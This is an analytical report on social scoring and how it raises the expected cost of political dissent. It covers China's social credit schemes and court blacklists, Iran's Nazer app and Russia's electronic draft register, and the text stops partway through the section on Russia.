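# Social scoring and the price of dissent

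## What is social scoring, and how can dissent have a price?

Social scoring is the practice of summarizing a person's conduct as a number, grade or listed status that affects how others treat them. Banks, landlords, online platforms and governments all rate people, but most of these ratings inform decisions about the same kind of conduct, as when a lender checks how someone handled earlier loans before granting a new one. Social scoring goes further by letting conduct in one area of life determine treatment in another, so an unpaid debt can keep someone off a train. When the record includes political conduct, authorities can set and change the penalty for a protest or a critical post, and citizens can foresee it.

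### Scores, blacklists and ratings

Suining, a county in eastern China, ran an early social scoring system. As Cristianini and Scantamburlo recount in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019), residents started with 1,000 points. They lost 50 for a drunk-driving conviction, 35 for having a child without permission and 30 to 50 for failing to repay a loan, and could recover the points after two to five years. The county sorted people by their points into classes from A to D. Class A had preferential access to jobs, while people in the lower classes faced closer scrutiny over loans, welfare, Party membership and enlistment in the army. State media criticised the experiment, and the county dropped the classes.

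A blacklist is a social score with only two values, listed or not listed, and the restrictions apply only to people on the list. In China, someone who evades a debt can be put on one and barred from high-speed trains, luxury hotels and fee-paying schools.

Financial credit scores serve a narrower purpose by estimating the risk of lending to someone. In the American FICO score, payment history counts for 35%, the amount owed for 30% and the length of the credit history for 15%. A person who pays card bills late will probably pay more interest on a car loan. A platform rating instead pools the judgements of other users. eBay introduced one soon after it opened, in response to allegations of cheating, according to *The Chinese Social Credit System* by Mac Síthigh and Siems. Drivers for some Uber services could lose access to the app if their average rating fell below 4.6 stars out of five.

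A late card payment affects borrowing and a rude driver loses driving work, but in Suining a drunk driver could have trouble getting a loan. An essay in Boston Review (2018) calls this spillover the "spiderweb" effect and illustrates it with a firm that pollutes a river. Under ordinary regulation, the owner faces only a civil or criminal penalty. Under social scoring, the owner might also lose the right to fly, pay more for loans and have their children turned away from good schools. The essay assumed China was building one national score. The national plans relied on lists instead, but lists can spread consequences in the same way.

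The boundary between credit scoring and social scoring is not sharp. Employers, landlords and utility companies in several countries consult credit records, so a file about loan repayments can influence who gets a job or a flat. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite, pointed out that flat-hunters in Germany have to show their rating from the credit agency Schufa, and that living in a poor neighbourhood can lower it. The same number can therefore serve as a financial credit score at a bank and a social score at a letting agency. Mac Síthigh and Siems accordingly treat the Chinese system as one instance of a wider phenomenon. The European Union's AI Act also counts unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the original data as one mark of the scoring it forbids.

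Linkage is the legal and technical connection that makes a service check a score or list before serving someone. It carries consequences from one area to another. A government may keep a file on a citizen, but the file has no consequences for them until the railway, the bank or the welfare office has to consult it.

### The expected loss from one act

Dissent is an act of open disagreement with those in power, such as protesting, petitioning or posting criticism. Compliance means not dissenting, whatever the person privately thinks. The price of dissent is the loss that a person can expect from one act of dissent:

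P = p × L

Here p is the chance that the authorities identify the person, and L is the value of what the person then loses.

Suppose a state withdraws a benefit of 100 a month for 12 months from anyone it identifies at a banned march. The loss, L, is 1,200. If the police can identify one marcher in a hundred, the expected price, P, is 12, which many people would pay to make a point. If cameras and software raise the rate to one in two, P rises to 600, or half a year's benefit, even though the penalty is the same. To reach 600 while still identifying only 1% of marchers, the state would need an L of 60,000, which is fifty years of the benefit. Few people have that much to lose, so a state that identifies almost nobody cannot raise P very far by increasing the penalty.

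The formula comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker of the University of Chicago set out in a 1968 essay. In the 1974 reprint, *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote p for the probability of conviction and f for the punishment, converted into money, which only convicted offenders bear. Raising either one reduces the number of offences. The price of dissent has the same structure, except that p becomes the probability of being identified. This is a large change because a conviction requires a court, while listing someone may require only a database entry.

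Becker's analysis also shows why cheap identification matters so much. If offenders care only about the product of p and f, and catching people is expensive, the least costly policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. Becker suggested this as a reason for the harsh penalties and rare convictions of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America. He added that fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer control" lower the cost of detection. Once detection is cheap enough, a state can afford a high p and leave L modest. Becker was writing about crime in general and did not apply the point to protest, but the algebra does not depend on the offence.

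Multiplying p by L assumes that people are neutral about risk, so that a 1% chance of losing 1,200 bothers them as much as a certain loss of 12. Someone who lives on the benefit will probably fear the gamble more. Suppose a person's yearly income is 1,500, including 1,200 from the benefit, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics. The 1% risk is then as bad as a certain loss of about 24, and a 50% risk is as bad as a certain loss of about 830. In Becker's framework, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty than to a higher chance of being caught, and the reverse is true of people who like risk. Becker inferred that criminals tend to like risk because judges had long held that certainty of punishment deters them better than severity. That inference doesn't show whether dissenters like risk, and they may well differ among themselves.

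Wrongly flagging people who stayed at home lowers the effective price of marching. If the software flags one in ten of them, staying at home carries an expected loss of 120, so avoiding the march saves 480 instead of 600. A system that punished marchers and bystanders at the same rate would be cruel, but it would give nobody a reason to stay away.

### How far the word "price" fits

In everyday use, a price is a payment for permission to do something. The legal scholar Robert Cooter used this idea to distinguish prices from sanctions in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984), which the magazine *Regulation* summarised in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985). A price is money that someone must pay for doing what the law permits, such as a parking fee, while a sanction is a penalty for doing what the law forbids. Officials who set a price accept that people will do the thing as long as they cover the cost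 to others, whereas officials who impose a sanction judge that nobody should do it at all.

By that test, most penalties for dissent are sanctions. A government that withdraws benefits from marchers does not treat the lost benefits as payment for permission to march. A penalty is closer to a price when the dissent is lawful. If criticizing a mayor is legal but takes 20 points off the critic's score, the points are like a price for speaking, even though the authority wants to discourage the speech.

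Cooter also distinguishes sanctions from prices by how they affect behaviour, and here "price" is more apt. A sanction imposes the full penalty as soon as someone crosses the line between the permitted and the forbidden. Since that penalty is usually more than enough to deter most people, few are close to changing their minds, and moderate changes in its size make little difference. A price rises smoothly with the amount of the activity, so many people are choosing between doing a little more and a little less, and a small change in the price alters what some of them do.

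*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) reproduces this contrast in a model of protest. Each person has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1 and a degree of boldness, which is how strongly they prefer acting on that desire to avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much to watch, how much to tolerate and how severely to punish, and it is more likely to notice more extreme acts. If the punishment is uniform, people either retreat to the tolerated level or express everything they want to. If it grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, people who want to dissent mildly dissent as much as they want, while those who want to dissent strongly tone it down to a middle level. With surveillance at 0.2, severity at 2, boldness at 1 and no tolerance, someone who would like to dissent at 0.6 settles for about 0.19 under proportional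 punishment and for nothing under uniform punishment. Uniform punishment thus works like Cooter's sanction and proportional punishment like a price. A blacklist has only two values, so it mostly works like a sanction, but a points scheme can work like a price.

Prices also convey information, as the economist Friedrich Hayek famously argued about markets. Both citizens and authorities can learn from the price of dissent. Citizens learn the likely price of an act from published rules, warnings and what happened to people they know. They respond to the price they believe they face, which a rumour of face-recognising cameras can raise as effectively as the cameras themselves. Authorities learn from how people respond. If 10,000 people march when P is 12 and 3,000 march when it is 600, then, all else equal, about 3,000 people value marching at more than 600. The other 7,000 have become compliant,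 but the authorities cannot tell from their absence whether they have changed their opinions. A penalty so heavy that nobody marches would reveal even less, so a government that wants information as well as quiet has some reason to keep the price moderate.

### From the act to the measured response

Six steps have to happen in order for the price signal to run in both directions. "Near real time" means the delay at each step is short compared with the time people take to decide whether to dissent again.

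1. Observe. Someone or something has to register the act: a camera, an informer, a platform's log of posts, a payment record. Speed requires that the data leave the device at once. Footage on a shop's hard drive may identify a marcher next month but cannot influence tomorrow's march.

2. Identify. The authorities have to attach the act to a particular person, which takes a register of faces, number plates, phone numbers or accounts that they compiled beforehand. Both steps feed into p. If cameras capture 80% of marchers and software names five in eight of those correctly, p is 50%.

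3. Record. The act goes into a file under the person's name or identity number, with a judgement about what kind of act it was and how serious. For this to happen within minutes, the categories must exist in advance and an official or a program must apply them without a hearing. The police, the welfare office and the other bodies involved also have to share one identifier.

4. Link. A bank, railway or welfare office has to consult the record before it serves the person. A live query at each transaction makes the loss immediate, whereas an office that receives a fresh copy of the list once a month can be a month late. The breadth of the linkage largely determines L: if only half of the services that a person needs check the list, the person can still turn to the rest.

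5. Announce. People have to learn that the loss followed from the act. A prompt message to the person does this, provided that it names the conduct; someone whose card simply stops working may blame the bank. Others need to hear of it too, or the price deters only those who have already paid it.

6. Measure the response. The authorities count marches, petitions or posts after the change and compare the count with what they would otherwise have expected. Computing power helps least here. If a movement marches every Saturday, there is one new observation a week, however fast the servers are. Online criticism gives a much denser series.

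Engineers would call most of this a feedback loop, in which a controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2013 that governments regulate society in this way, with clear outcomes, real-time measurement and rules that officials adjust to the results. Cristianini and Scantamburlo examine what such a system would need. Announcement is the one step that a thermostat lacks, and it is needed because a penalty changes the conduct of people who have not yet suffered it only if they know about it.

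An Iranian police app called Nazer already joins several of the steps, namely observation, identification and announcement. UN investigators described it in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025), which is quoted in The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. A user who sees a woman without a headscarf in a vehicle enters the place, time and number plate. The app then flags the vehicle online, alerts the police and texts the registered owner in real time, warning that the vehicle will be impounded if such messages are ignored. Because the plate identifies the owner, who may be a relative, an employer or a taxi firm, the threatened loss can fall on someone other than the woman, and that owner then has a motive to put pressure on her. An officer still has to impound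 the car.

The model by Daymude and colleagues gives some idea of how much speed matters at the last step. Their simulated authority makes a small random change to its policy each round, measures the effect on dissent and on its own punishment costs, and keeps the change if the total falls. In their illustrated run, with 100,000 people, it suppresses nearly all dissent by round 5,000. They assume a round lasts days to weeks. 5,000 rounds would take more than 13 years at one day per round, but about seven months at one hour per round. A real government would search less blindly, so only the 24-fold ratio between these durations is useful, not the durations themselves.

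### Compared with prison and police violence

Governments have always been able to punish dissent by jailing or beating people, and p × L covers those penalties too. Withholding services lets an authority adjust the loss more finely. A prison sentence can be set in days, but the first day causes most of the disruption through the arrest, missed work and criminal record. A scheme like Suining's can deduct 35 points for one act and 50 for another, or suspend a benefit for a single month. A blacklist is less precise because its operators can vary only how long someone stays on it and which services check it.

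The loss can also occur without anyone deciding each case. Police work relies heavily on labour. Becker cites figures for 1965 that put wages and salaries at 85 to 90% of American police costs, and spending on seven major felonies at about $2,000 per arrest. Prisons then need guards, buildings and food. Fines cost society almost nothing beyond their collection, because someone else receives what the offender loses. A withheld benefit is similar, but a travel ban is not, since the railway loses a passenger. In either case, once the linkage exists, refusing the thousandth person costs hardly more than refusing the first. The economist Jean Tirole has modelled a further saving, in which friends and strangers do part of the punishing by shunning people with low scores.

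Officials can adjust the penalty quickly because its size is an entry in a system. They can cut a 12-month suspension to six, restore it after a quiet summer, or try different lengths in neighboring provinces. Changing prison terms usually requires new legislation or new instructions to judges, and officials can't undo a beating. A restriction that they can lift also gives the person a continuing reason to behave, much as Suining's residents could regain points only by waiting.

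Critics can also lose services they use every day. Ghazi writes in *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics* that cutting off critics' SIM cards has become one of the Iranian authorities' more effective punishments, with effects well beyond the loss of phone service. In Indonesia, Bank Mandiri froze a protest coordinator's account in August 2026. Civil groups said the timing raised fears that banking powers were being used to restrict protest, Hanung and Tasyarani report in *Freezing of protester's bank account draws flak* (2026), though the timing alone does not establish the bank's motive. Neither penalty requires a score, only a named person and a company that can cut off a service. Such penalties work only on people who depend on what the company or the state provides. Authorities can withhold little from someone who draws no benefits, seldom travels and keeps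 savings in cash, so they still need the police to act against that person.

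## Does China's social credit system score political behaviour?

China has no national score that rates each citizen, for politics or anything else. But some local governments have deducted points for petitioning or spreading false claims, and the national blacklists help enforce censorship rules along with other laws. Whether political behaviour enters someone's record depends on where they live, the year, and often whether the police or a court has already punished them for it.

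### Four kinds of record

The name "social credit system" covers records that different bodies keep for different purposes. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, runs a financial credit register. Its Credit Reference Centre, founded in 2006, collects information from banks, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere.

Ministries and courts keep blacklists of people and firms, along with "redlists" of those they want to reward. The best-known blacklist is the courts' list of people who have failed to obey a judgment, typically an order to pay a debt. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, leads this part of the system. Agencies have agreed to penalise people on one another's blacklists. *Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024) counts 51 such agreements at the national level. It reports an analysis that found 226 punishable acts in them, of which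 214 were already illegal and 12 were breaches of contract. Existing law already provided for 91% of the penalties. The rest were new, such as refusing a permit to anyone on a blacklist.

Some cities run point schemes, which come closest to the popular picture of social credit. About 19 of China's 330 or so cities have one, according to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford SCCEI research brief. A central policy document of 2006 confined "credit" to loans, taxes, contracts and product quality, a former central bank official told Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019), but these city schemes added much else. Many of the benefits are small. In Suqian, residents graded A+ get 20% off bus-card top-ups of up to 200 yuan a month and may keep library books for two months, under the municipal government's rules on rewards for trustworthy residents, *关于应用信用积分等级对守信个人实施联合激励的实施细则*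 (2025).

The fourth record is a private one, Zhima Credit (also called Sesame Credit), launched by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. It gives users a score between 350 and 950. *Give us a little social credit* (Devereaux and Peng, 2019) gives the weights as 35% for credit history, 25% for purchases, 20% for income and assets, 15% for personal information and 5% for social behaviour on the platform.

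### How people came to expect a single score

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would build a social credit system by 2020. Its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) contains a good deal of moral language about sincerity and traditional virtues, and promises rewards for keeping trust and constraints for breaking it. Mistreanu (2018), reporting for the magazine Foreign Policy, quoted the plan's best-known line, that discredited people should find it hard "to take a single step". The plan's examples of dishonesty were more ordinary, and included tax evasion, counterfeit goods, unsafe food, benefit fraud and academic misconduct.

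The central bank then let eight companies try out credit scoring from 2015, and Zhima Credit became the most popular of these trials. The official plan had a moral purpose and a deadline, and the app showed each user a three-digit number, so foreign reporters could easily mistake the app for an early version of the plan. Devereaux and Peng described Zhima as a leading contender for the national system, and they read the planning documents as a clear plan for a single score covering economic, moral and political conduct.

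Press coverage also focused on 2020, which gave the impression that an integrated system would start that year, as the Berlin research institute MERICS notes in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022). The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* quotes Mike Pence, then the American vice-president, who spoke of "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". It also describes reports in which an algorithm controlled the lives of 1.4 billion people with a score that changed in real time.

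By then the central bank had ended the companies' trials. In early 2018 it licensed a single new firm, Baihang Credit, in which the eight companies hold 8% each and an industry association holds the other 36%. Lin Junyue, one of the system's designers, told The Nation that a nationwide grade for individuals was not the aim. The magazine reported that 43 municipalities were testing the system, each with its own criteria. MERICS likewise concluded that an all-encompassing score had never been part of the plan, and the plan's deadline passed without one.

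Zhima Credit also seems poorly suited to punishing dissent. Devereaux and Peng repeat a claim from a 2017 magazine article that mentioning Tiananmen Square could lower a person's credit score, but they do not link it to any published rule. Zhima's formula is secret, so outsiders cannot exclude the possibility. But if the published weights apply evenly to the 600-point range, all social behaviour on the platform combined could move a score by at most 30 points.

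### Suining's deductions for speech and petitions

The points scheme that Suining county introduced in 2010 penalised some speech. The fullest account is *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a doctoral thesis on social credit. In 2009 the county's Party committee published a book describing local people as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious", and officials blamed local customs for the weak economy. The officials surveyed residents, revised their plan 19 times and settled on 29 acts that would change a person's score.

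The largest deduction, 100 points, was for spreading misinformation or libel. The deduction for theft was 50. Class A required more than 970 points, so a single finding of misinformation or libel would remove a resident with a clean record from it and end their priority for jobs, school places and social security. Five findings would put the same resident below 600 points and into class D, whose members could not apply for a business licence. The item was not purely political, since false rumours can do real harm, but county officials who dislike argument have an obvious reason to classify complaints about them as misinformation.

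Suining also deducted points for "unauthorised" petitions. Petitioning is the long-established practice of taking a grievance, often about local officials, to a more senior office. It is legal, but local officials often discourage it because it bypasses them. Devereaux and Peng report that the county revised its scheme after intense opposition to these deductions.

The scheme attracted attention because of how the county publicised it. The credit office collected 1,064 good acts and 3,352 bad ones in its first two months, according to a blog post by its director, translated in Global Voices' *China county citizens subject to moral appraisal* (2010). The county published all the good acts and more than 1,900 of the bad ones, with names and addresses, online and on the front page of the local newspaper. One resident lost 420 points for missing 14 loan payments, leaving a score of 580 and a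 D grade. Yet most people in the county, including many who had been named, did not know the scheme existed, according to *New law allows public posting of citizens' credit records* (Shang, 2010), a report in the state-run China Daily. Its penalties for petitions or rumours could not have deterred people who did not know about it.

Most of the critics were Chinese, and they wrote openly. Some compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupiers issued during the war to pick out likely resisters. An editor at the state news agency Xinhua complained that ordinary people would be punished harshly for every small mistake while corrupt officials lived comfortably. A blogger could find no law that authorised the county's scheme.

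Knight found that Suining then reformed the scheme, removing deductions for a few activities and keeping the details from the press. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the 100-point deduction survived. English-language accounts often report instead that the county closed the scheme.

Other places later took points from petitioners. MIT Technology Review's *China’s social credit system isn’t as Orwellian as it sounds* mentions a man who lost 950 of his 1,000 points because he kept asking the government for help with his mother's medical dispute. He lost 10 points for each petition, which implies 95 petitions. The penalty was small for a single petition but ruinous for someone who kept petitioning, and it evidently did not stop him.

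### Rongcheng, before and after 2021

Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, built the best-known scheme. Under its 2016 rules, everyone began with 1,000 points. Kuo counts 570 kinds of conduct for which residents could lose points and 150 for which they could gain them. Residents with scores above 1,050 were graded AAA, and those with scores below 600 were graded D. Residents graded C or D lost social benefits and subsidies, and the city restricted their access to loans and jobs.

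Some events lowered a resident's grade immediately, whatever their score. Administrative detention, which the police can impose for up to 15 days without a trial, took a resident straight to C. This rule could affect protesters without mentioning protest, because anyone the police detained at a demonstration for disturbing public order also risked losing benefits.

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas found that one city's rules did list political acts as offences. They analysed the 2019 rulebook of a "national model" city that they call Meritown, interviewed more than 100 residents and officials, and published the results in 2024. According to the Stanford brief's summary, 265 of the city's 389 rules punished something, and 71 offences were severe enough to lower a resident's grade immediately. Political offences made up 25% of the severe ones, or about 18, more than any other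 category. Two-thirds of the political offences concerned petitioning. Residents whose grade fell to D faced police monitoring.

Meritown may be Rongcheng under another name. Rongcheng issued a rulebook in 2019 with almost the same title as Meritown's, and both schemes start at 1,000 points and have eight grades from AAA to D. The researchers do not identify the city, so counting the two as independent cases would be unwise.

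The central government then limited what cities could do with their scores. In July 2019 a Beijing newspaper reported the NDRC's position that cities may use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them or restrict their basic public services or legal rights. Rongcheng rewrote its rules in 2021. The new rules deduct points for 70 kinds of conduct, down from 570, stop agencies from penalising people for a low score and let residents opt out of scoring. Residents now lose points only for breaking the law or for conduct that an authority has formally established, so a petition should no longer lower a person's score unless the authorities have punished them for it.

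The new rules treat online speech in the same way. Posting negative information does not itself lower a person's score, but being blacklisted for seriously disrupting "the order of cyberspace transmissions" lowers their rating directly to D. A criminal record has the same effect, so a conviction for a political offence still lowers the rating. Chinese law punishes spreading rumours that disturb public order and taking part in banned "cult organisations", a label the government applies to the spiritual movement Falun Gong.

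Even if punishment is banned, people can still lose rewards. Rongcheng gives AAA residents free public transport and lets them enter hospital without a deposit for bills below 50,000 yuan. Residents graded AA or higher can borrow up to 300,000 yuan without a guarantor. Kuo also found that most public institutions in the city require job applicants to have a grade above C, which in effect penalises people with lower grades who want to work there.

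MERICS reported in 2022 that local governments had either ended their point schemes or made them voluntary where these went beyond what the law requires. But village schemes have continued to appear. In July 2023 the government of Ji'an, a town in Chongqing, published *吉安镇推广运用乡村治理积分制实施方案*, a plan for scoring households on ten rules of conduct that cover local customs, village rules and the upkeep of homes and surroundings. Each family member's conduct changes the whole household's score, so relatives have a reason to make one another follow the rules.

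### What officials may put on a list

Since about 2017, the main restraint has been a requirement that every entry have a legal basis. Shanghai defined social credit that year as compliance with legal and contractual obligations, and 20 provincial governments had adopted the definition by the time Kuo wrote. Jiangsu, which includes Suining, now requires a legal basis and an effective ruling or administrative decision before an agency may call anyone untrustworthy.

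The Party and the State Council extended this approach on 31 March 2025 with 23 measures. Interesse explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that officials may impose only penalties explicitly based in laws or regulations, must distinguish minor from serious dishonesty, and must notify people and let them appeal. The measures also call for new blacklists in property, recruitment, long-term energy contracts and internet services. The internet list matters most for dissent because it covers livestreamers and others who publish online. If it includes people who break content rules, a commentator could lose commercial opportunities as well as an account.

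A national statute would settle more of this. The NDRC and other agencies published a draft in November 2022, but Kuo notes that it doesn't clearly define social credit and defines dishonesty as whatever state bodies confirm to be dishonest in accordance with the law. The statute was still not in force on 17 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026), a page that tracks Chinese legislation. The 2026 criteria for grading cities' credit work suggest how the government manages without a statute. They are listed in Huanan County government's *《城市信用监测预警指标（2026年版）》责任分工*, which assigns the tasks to local departments. Cities earn marks for republishing five governing documents, all of them policy opinions, plans or ministerial rules, and for uploading data on health insurance, housing funds, and water and electricity bills, in proportion to the number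 of firms in the city. Those data help banks judge small businesses and reveal little about anyone's politics.

Requiring a legal basis protects people from a county that invents its own offences, as Suining did, but it does much less for people whose dissent is illegal. MERICS points out that the system enforces every law and regulation, including censorship rules.

### An enforcement tool or an infrastructure for control?

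Specialists in Chinese law and policy mostly see social credit as a fragmented set of tools for getting people and firms to obey existing rules. In *China's Social Credit System*, Creemers (2018) called it an "ecosystem of initiatives" and a relatively crude tool, and still described it as fairly low-tech in a later report for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics. According to MERICS, companies are the main target, and the treatment of individuals centres on unpaid debts. MERICS also calls social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring projects because it relies heavily on human investigations and reports. Only 10 to 25% of the entries on various sectoral blacklists reached the central databases.

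Critics pay more attention to what the system would allow. *From datafication to data state* describes an ambition to evaluate people's political lives as well as their economic, social, legal and moral lives. *The Social Credit System* (2019), a thesis on the rule of law, traces the idea to "social management", a style of government that does not rely on law in the usual sense. It also objects that the key terms have no legal definition. Without a definition of "untrustworthy", officials can apply the term to people they consider troublemakers.

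The disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give present use versus possible use, and less about the facts. The specialists have the stronger case on present use. The documents show no national political score, and since 2019 the central government has narrowed what cities may do.

Evidence also supports the critics' concern, because officials have quickly added new purposes to the system. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Meritown began deducting 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarding up to 100 for helping with disease control. Some cities blacklisted people who evaded quarantine or hid their travel history. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. MERICS treats that case as an abuse of the system, since withdrawing a child from school has nothing to do with credit. The threat was also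 aimed at a protest, and officials needed only an existing list and a willingness to misuse it. Whether the 2025 measures would prevent this next time depends on whether a blacklisted parent can win an appeal against the government that blacklisted them.

The Chinese state has far more direct ways to punish dissent than social credit, and it runs them separately. Censors delete posts and close accounts, and the police question, detain and prosecute people. MERICS found that political surveillance belongs to other domestic security systems, which have advanced faster than social credit and under far fewer limits. In Xinjiang, the western region where the government has interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and picks out people for officers to investigate. Some of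 those people have ended up in the camps. The platform has no system for earning back points or getting discounts for good conduct. For most Chinese dissidents, detention accounts for far more of the expected loss from dissent than anything a credit office can withhold.

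## How does an entry on a list become a refused ticket or a frozen account?

A list entry leads to a refusal when a ticket office, bank or border post checks a person's identity against a linked list and finds a match. China's courts use such checks against people who ignore judgments, and Russia's army uses them against men who ignore call-up papers. Canada briefly used them against protesters in 2022. Only the Canadian measures targeted dissent, but the Chinese and Russian ones affect far more people, and a government could use the same links to penalise critics.

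### China's list of court defaulters

The process begins when someone wins an ordinary lawsuit, the loser fails to comply with the judgment, and the winner asks the court to enforce it. The court sends the loser a notice that includes a warning about the list. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2013 and amended in 2017, judges list people who can comply but refuse. They also list people who hide assets, obstruct enforcement or break an order limiting their spending. A listing takes effect on the day the judge makes it.

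Each entry includes the person's name and national identity number. Chinese citizens keep the same number for life and give it to banks, employers, hotels and railways, so any of these can match someone to the court's data without knowing anything about the lawsuit.

The court needs other bodies to run those checks. In January 2016 it signed an agreement with the NDRC and 42 other bodies that set out 55 penalties for defaulters, including limits on loans, state subsidies and civil service jobs. Officials call such agreements between agencies "joint punishment", and this was one of the national ones that Kuo counted.

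Railways and airlines sell tickets in the passenger's name, so a traveller has to give an identity number to book. Within seconds, the booking system checks the number against the carrier's copy of the court's list and blocks the sale if it finds a match. A new entry therefore takes effect as soon as it reaches that copy, without any decision by the ticket clerk.

Judges must issue an order restricting spending against everyone on the list, and may issue one against other debtors. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2015 rules, the order forbids flights, all seats on the fastest trains, stays in starred hotels, golf, holidays, buying property and sending children to expensive private schools. Debtors can still take ordinary trains and sit in second class on the slower bullet trains. *Refined social credit system boosts market environment improvement*, an article in the state magazine Beijing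 Review, says that defaulters' basic living needs remain unaffected. That is roughly true of the limits on purchases, but the article also mentions restrictions on employment, which can do someone much more harm than a ban on flying.

Publication also harms the people listed, even if no agency checks the list. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court has put the list online since 2013, with names and partly hidden identity numbers, and uses the exposure to press people to comply. Neighbours, employers and business partners can search it. Some local courts have also shown debtors' photographs on public screens.

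The checks do not stop everyone. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu, in Jiangsu province, who bought air and high-speed rail tickets despite a ban and made 25 trips abroad. With his own bank account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. Courts also back the list with ordinary criminal punishment. Gu was eventually convicted of refusing to comply with a judgment, one of 4,461 people whom Chinese courts held criminally liable for this in 2025.

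### Getting off the list

Under the court's 2017 rules, a debtor should come off the list within three working days of paying or of the creditor asking for the removal. People whom a judge listed for misconduct such as hiding assets stay on for two years. The judge can extend that by one to three years, or shorten it if they cooperate. Someone who disputes the listing applies to the court that made it, which has 15 days to review the objection, and can then go to the next court up.

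Other negative credit records follow a separate procedure, which the NDRC revised with effect from 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's briefing for companies, sets out the new rules. They sort records into three levels:

| Level | Typical trigger | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warning or small fine | Up to 3 months |
| General | Large fine or confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
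| Serious | Loss of a licence, or a place on a list of seriously dishonest subjects | 1 to 3 years |

A company can apply for removal once the minimum period is over, if it has corrected the conduct, met its obligations and made a public promise of good faith. It applies through the Credit China website, which must give a result within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. If it submits false documents, it gets a new record that stays public for three years. When the maximum period ends, the record disappears without an application, which makes it much less harmful than an entry that stays until an official chooses to lift it.

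The defaulter list has been shrinking. Courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million, according to Supreme People's Court figures in Zhitong Caijing (2025). That was the first decline since the list began. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reports that new entries fell by 9% in the first quarter of 2025, but they fell by only 2.46% over the first half, to 1.033 million, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). About 1.116 million people came off the list in the same six months. Cao reports a further decline for 2025 as a whole.

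Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the Supreme People's Court, credits the fall to judicial pressure and the social credit system. Part of the fall probably comes from a change in whom judges list. According to GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement*, the court has told judges since 2024 to separate debtors who will not pay from those who cannot. Someone with no assets should therefore not be on the list. New enforcement cases rose by 13.62% in the first half of 2025, so people were not taking fewer unpaid judgments to court.

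New lists are still appearing elsewhere. In July 2026 the financial regulator announced that it would blacklist severe violators for three years, starting in October, according to Caixin Global's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026).

### How the list caught a journalist

Liu Hu, an investigative journalist from Chongqing, had accused officials of corruption. He lost a defamation suit over one of his accusations, and the court ordered him to apologise and pay. In some published accounts, the court then rejected his apology, while in others he refused to pay an additional fee. Either way, the court treated him as a defaulter, and in 2017 he found that he could not book a flight. He told the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail that nobody had notified him in advance.

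One judge found Liu's words unlawful, another decided that he had not complied with the judgment, and the booking system treated his number like that of someone who had defaulted on a car loan. No official had to score his opinions. Any political bias would have entered at the first stage, in how the court applied defamation law to a critic of officials. The absence of a political score in China therefore gives critics limited protection.

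For a journalist in Liu's position, the list increases L, the possible loss. The damages in a defamation case may be small, but an unpaid 5,000 yuan can lead to the same travel ban as an unpaid 5 million. An order to apologise is even harder to satisfy than an order to pay. A debtor can pay a bill they think is unjust, but a critic who believes their accusation must publicly say the opposite to get off the list. Economists use the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view one does not hold because one fears the consequences of stating the true one.

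Courts in many countries enforce defamation judgments, and people whom a journalist has falsely accused deserve a remedy. Liu's case establishes only that courts can put a critic on a list built for debts without changing the list's rules. It does not establish that the accusation was true or that Chinese courts often list critics this way. The totals for the defaulter list don't show how often this happens, because they do not separate defamation judgments from unpaid loans.

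### Russia's call-up register

Russian officials used to have to hand call-up papers to each man in person, so men could avoid the draft by not answering the door. An April 2023 law gave electronic notices the same force as paper ones and created a register to carry them. The law made citizens responsible for checking for a summons, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s lower house backs digital draft notices, legal consequences for evading mobilisation* (2023) explained. The register holds each man's address, workplace, education, tax filings, pension records, medical data and court history, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025).

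The military enlistment office makes the entry by issuing a summons, which appears in a man's account on Gosuslugi, the state's online services portal. Russians verify these accounts with their passport and pension insurance number, so the summons is linked to identifiers that other offices already use. The law treats the summons as delivered after seven days, even if he never opens it.

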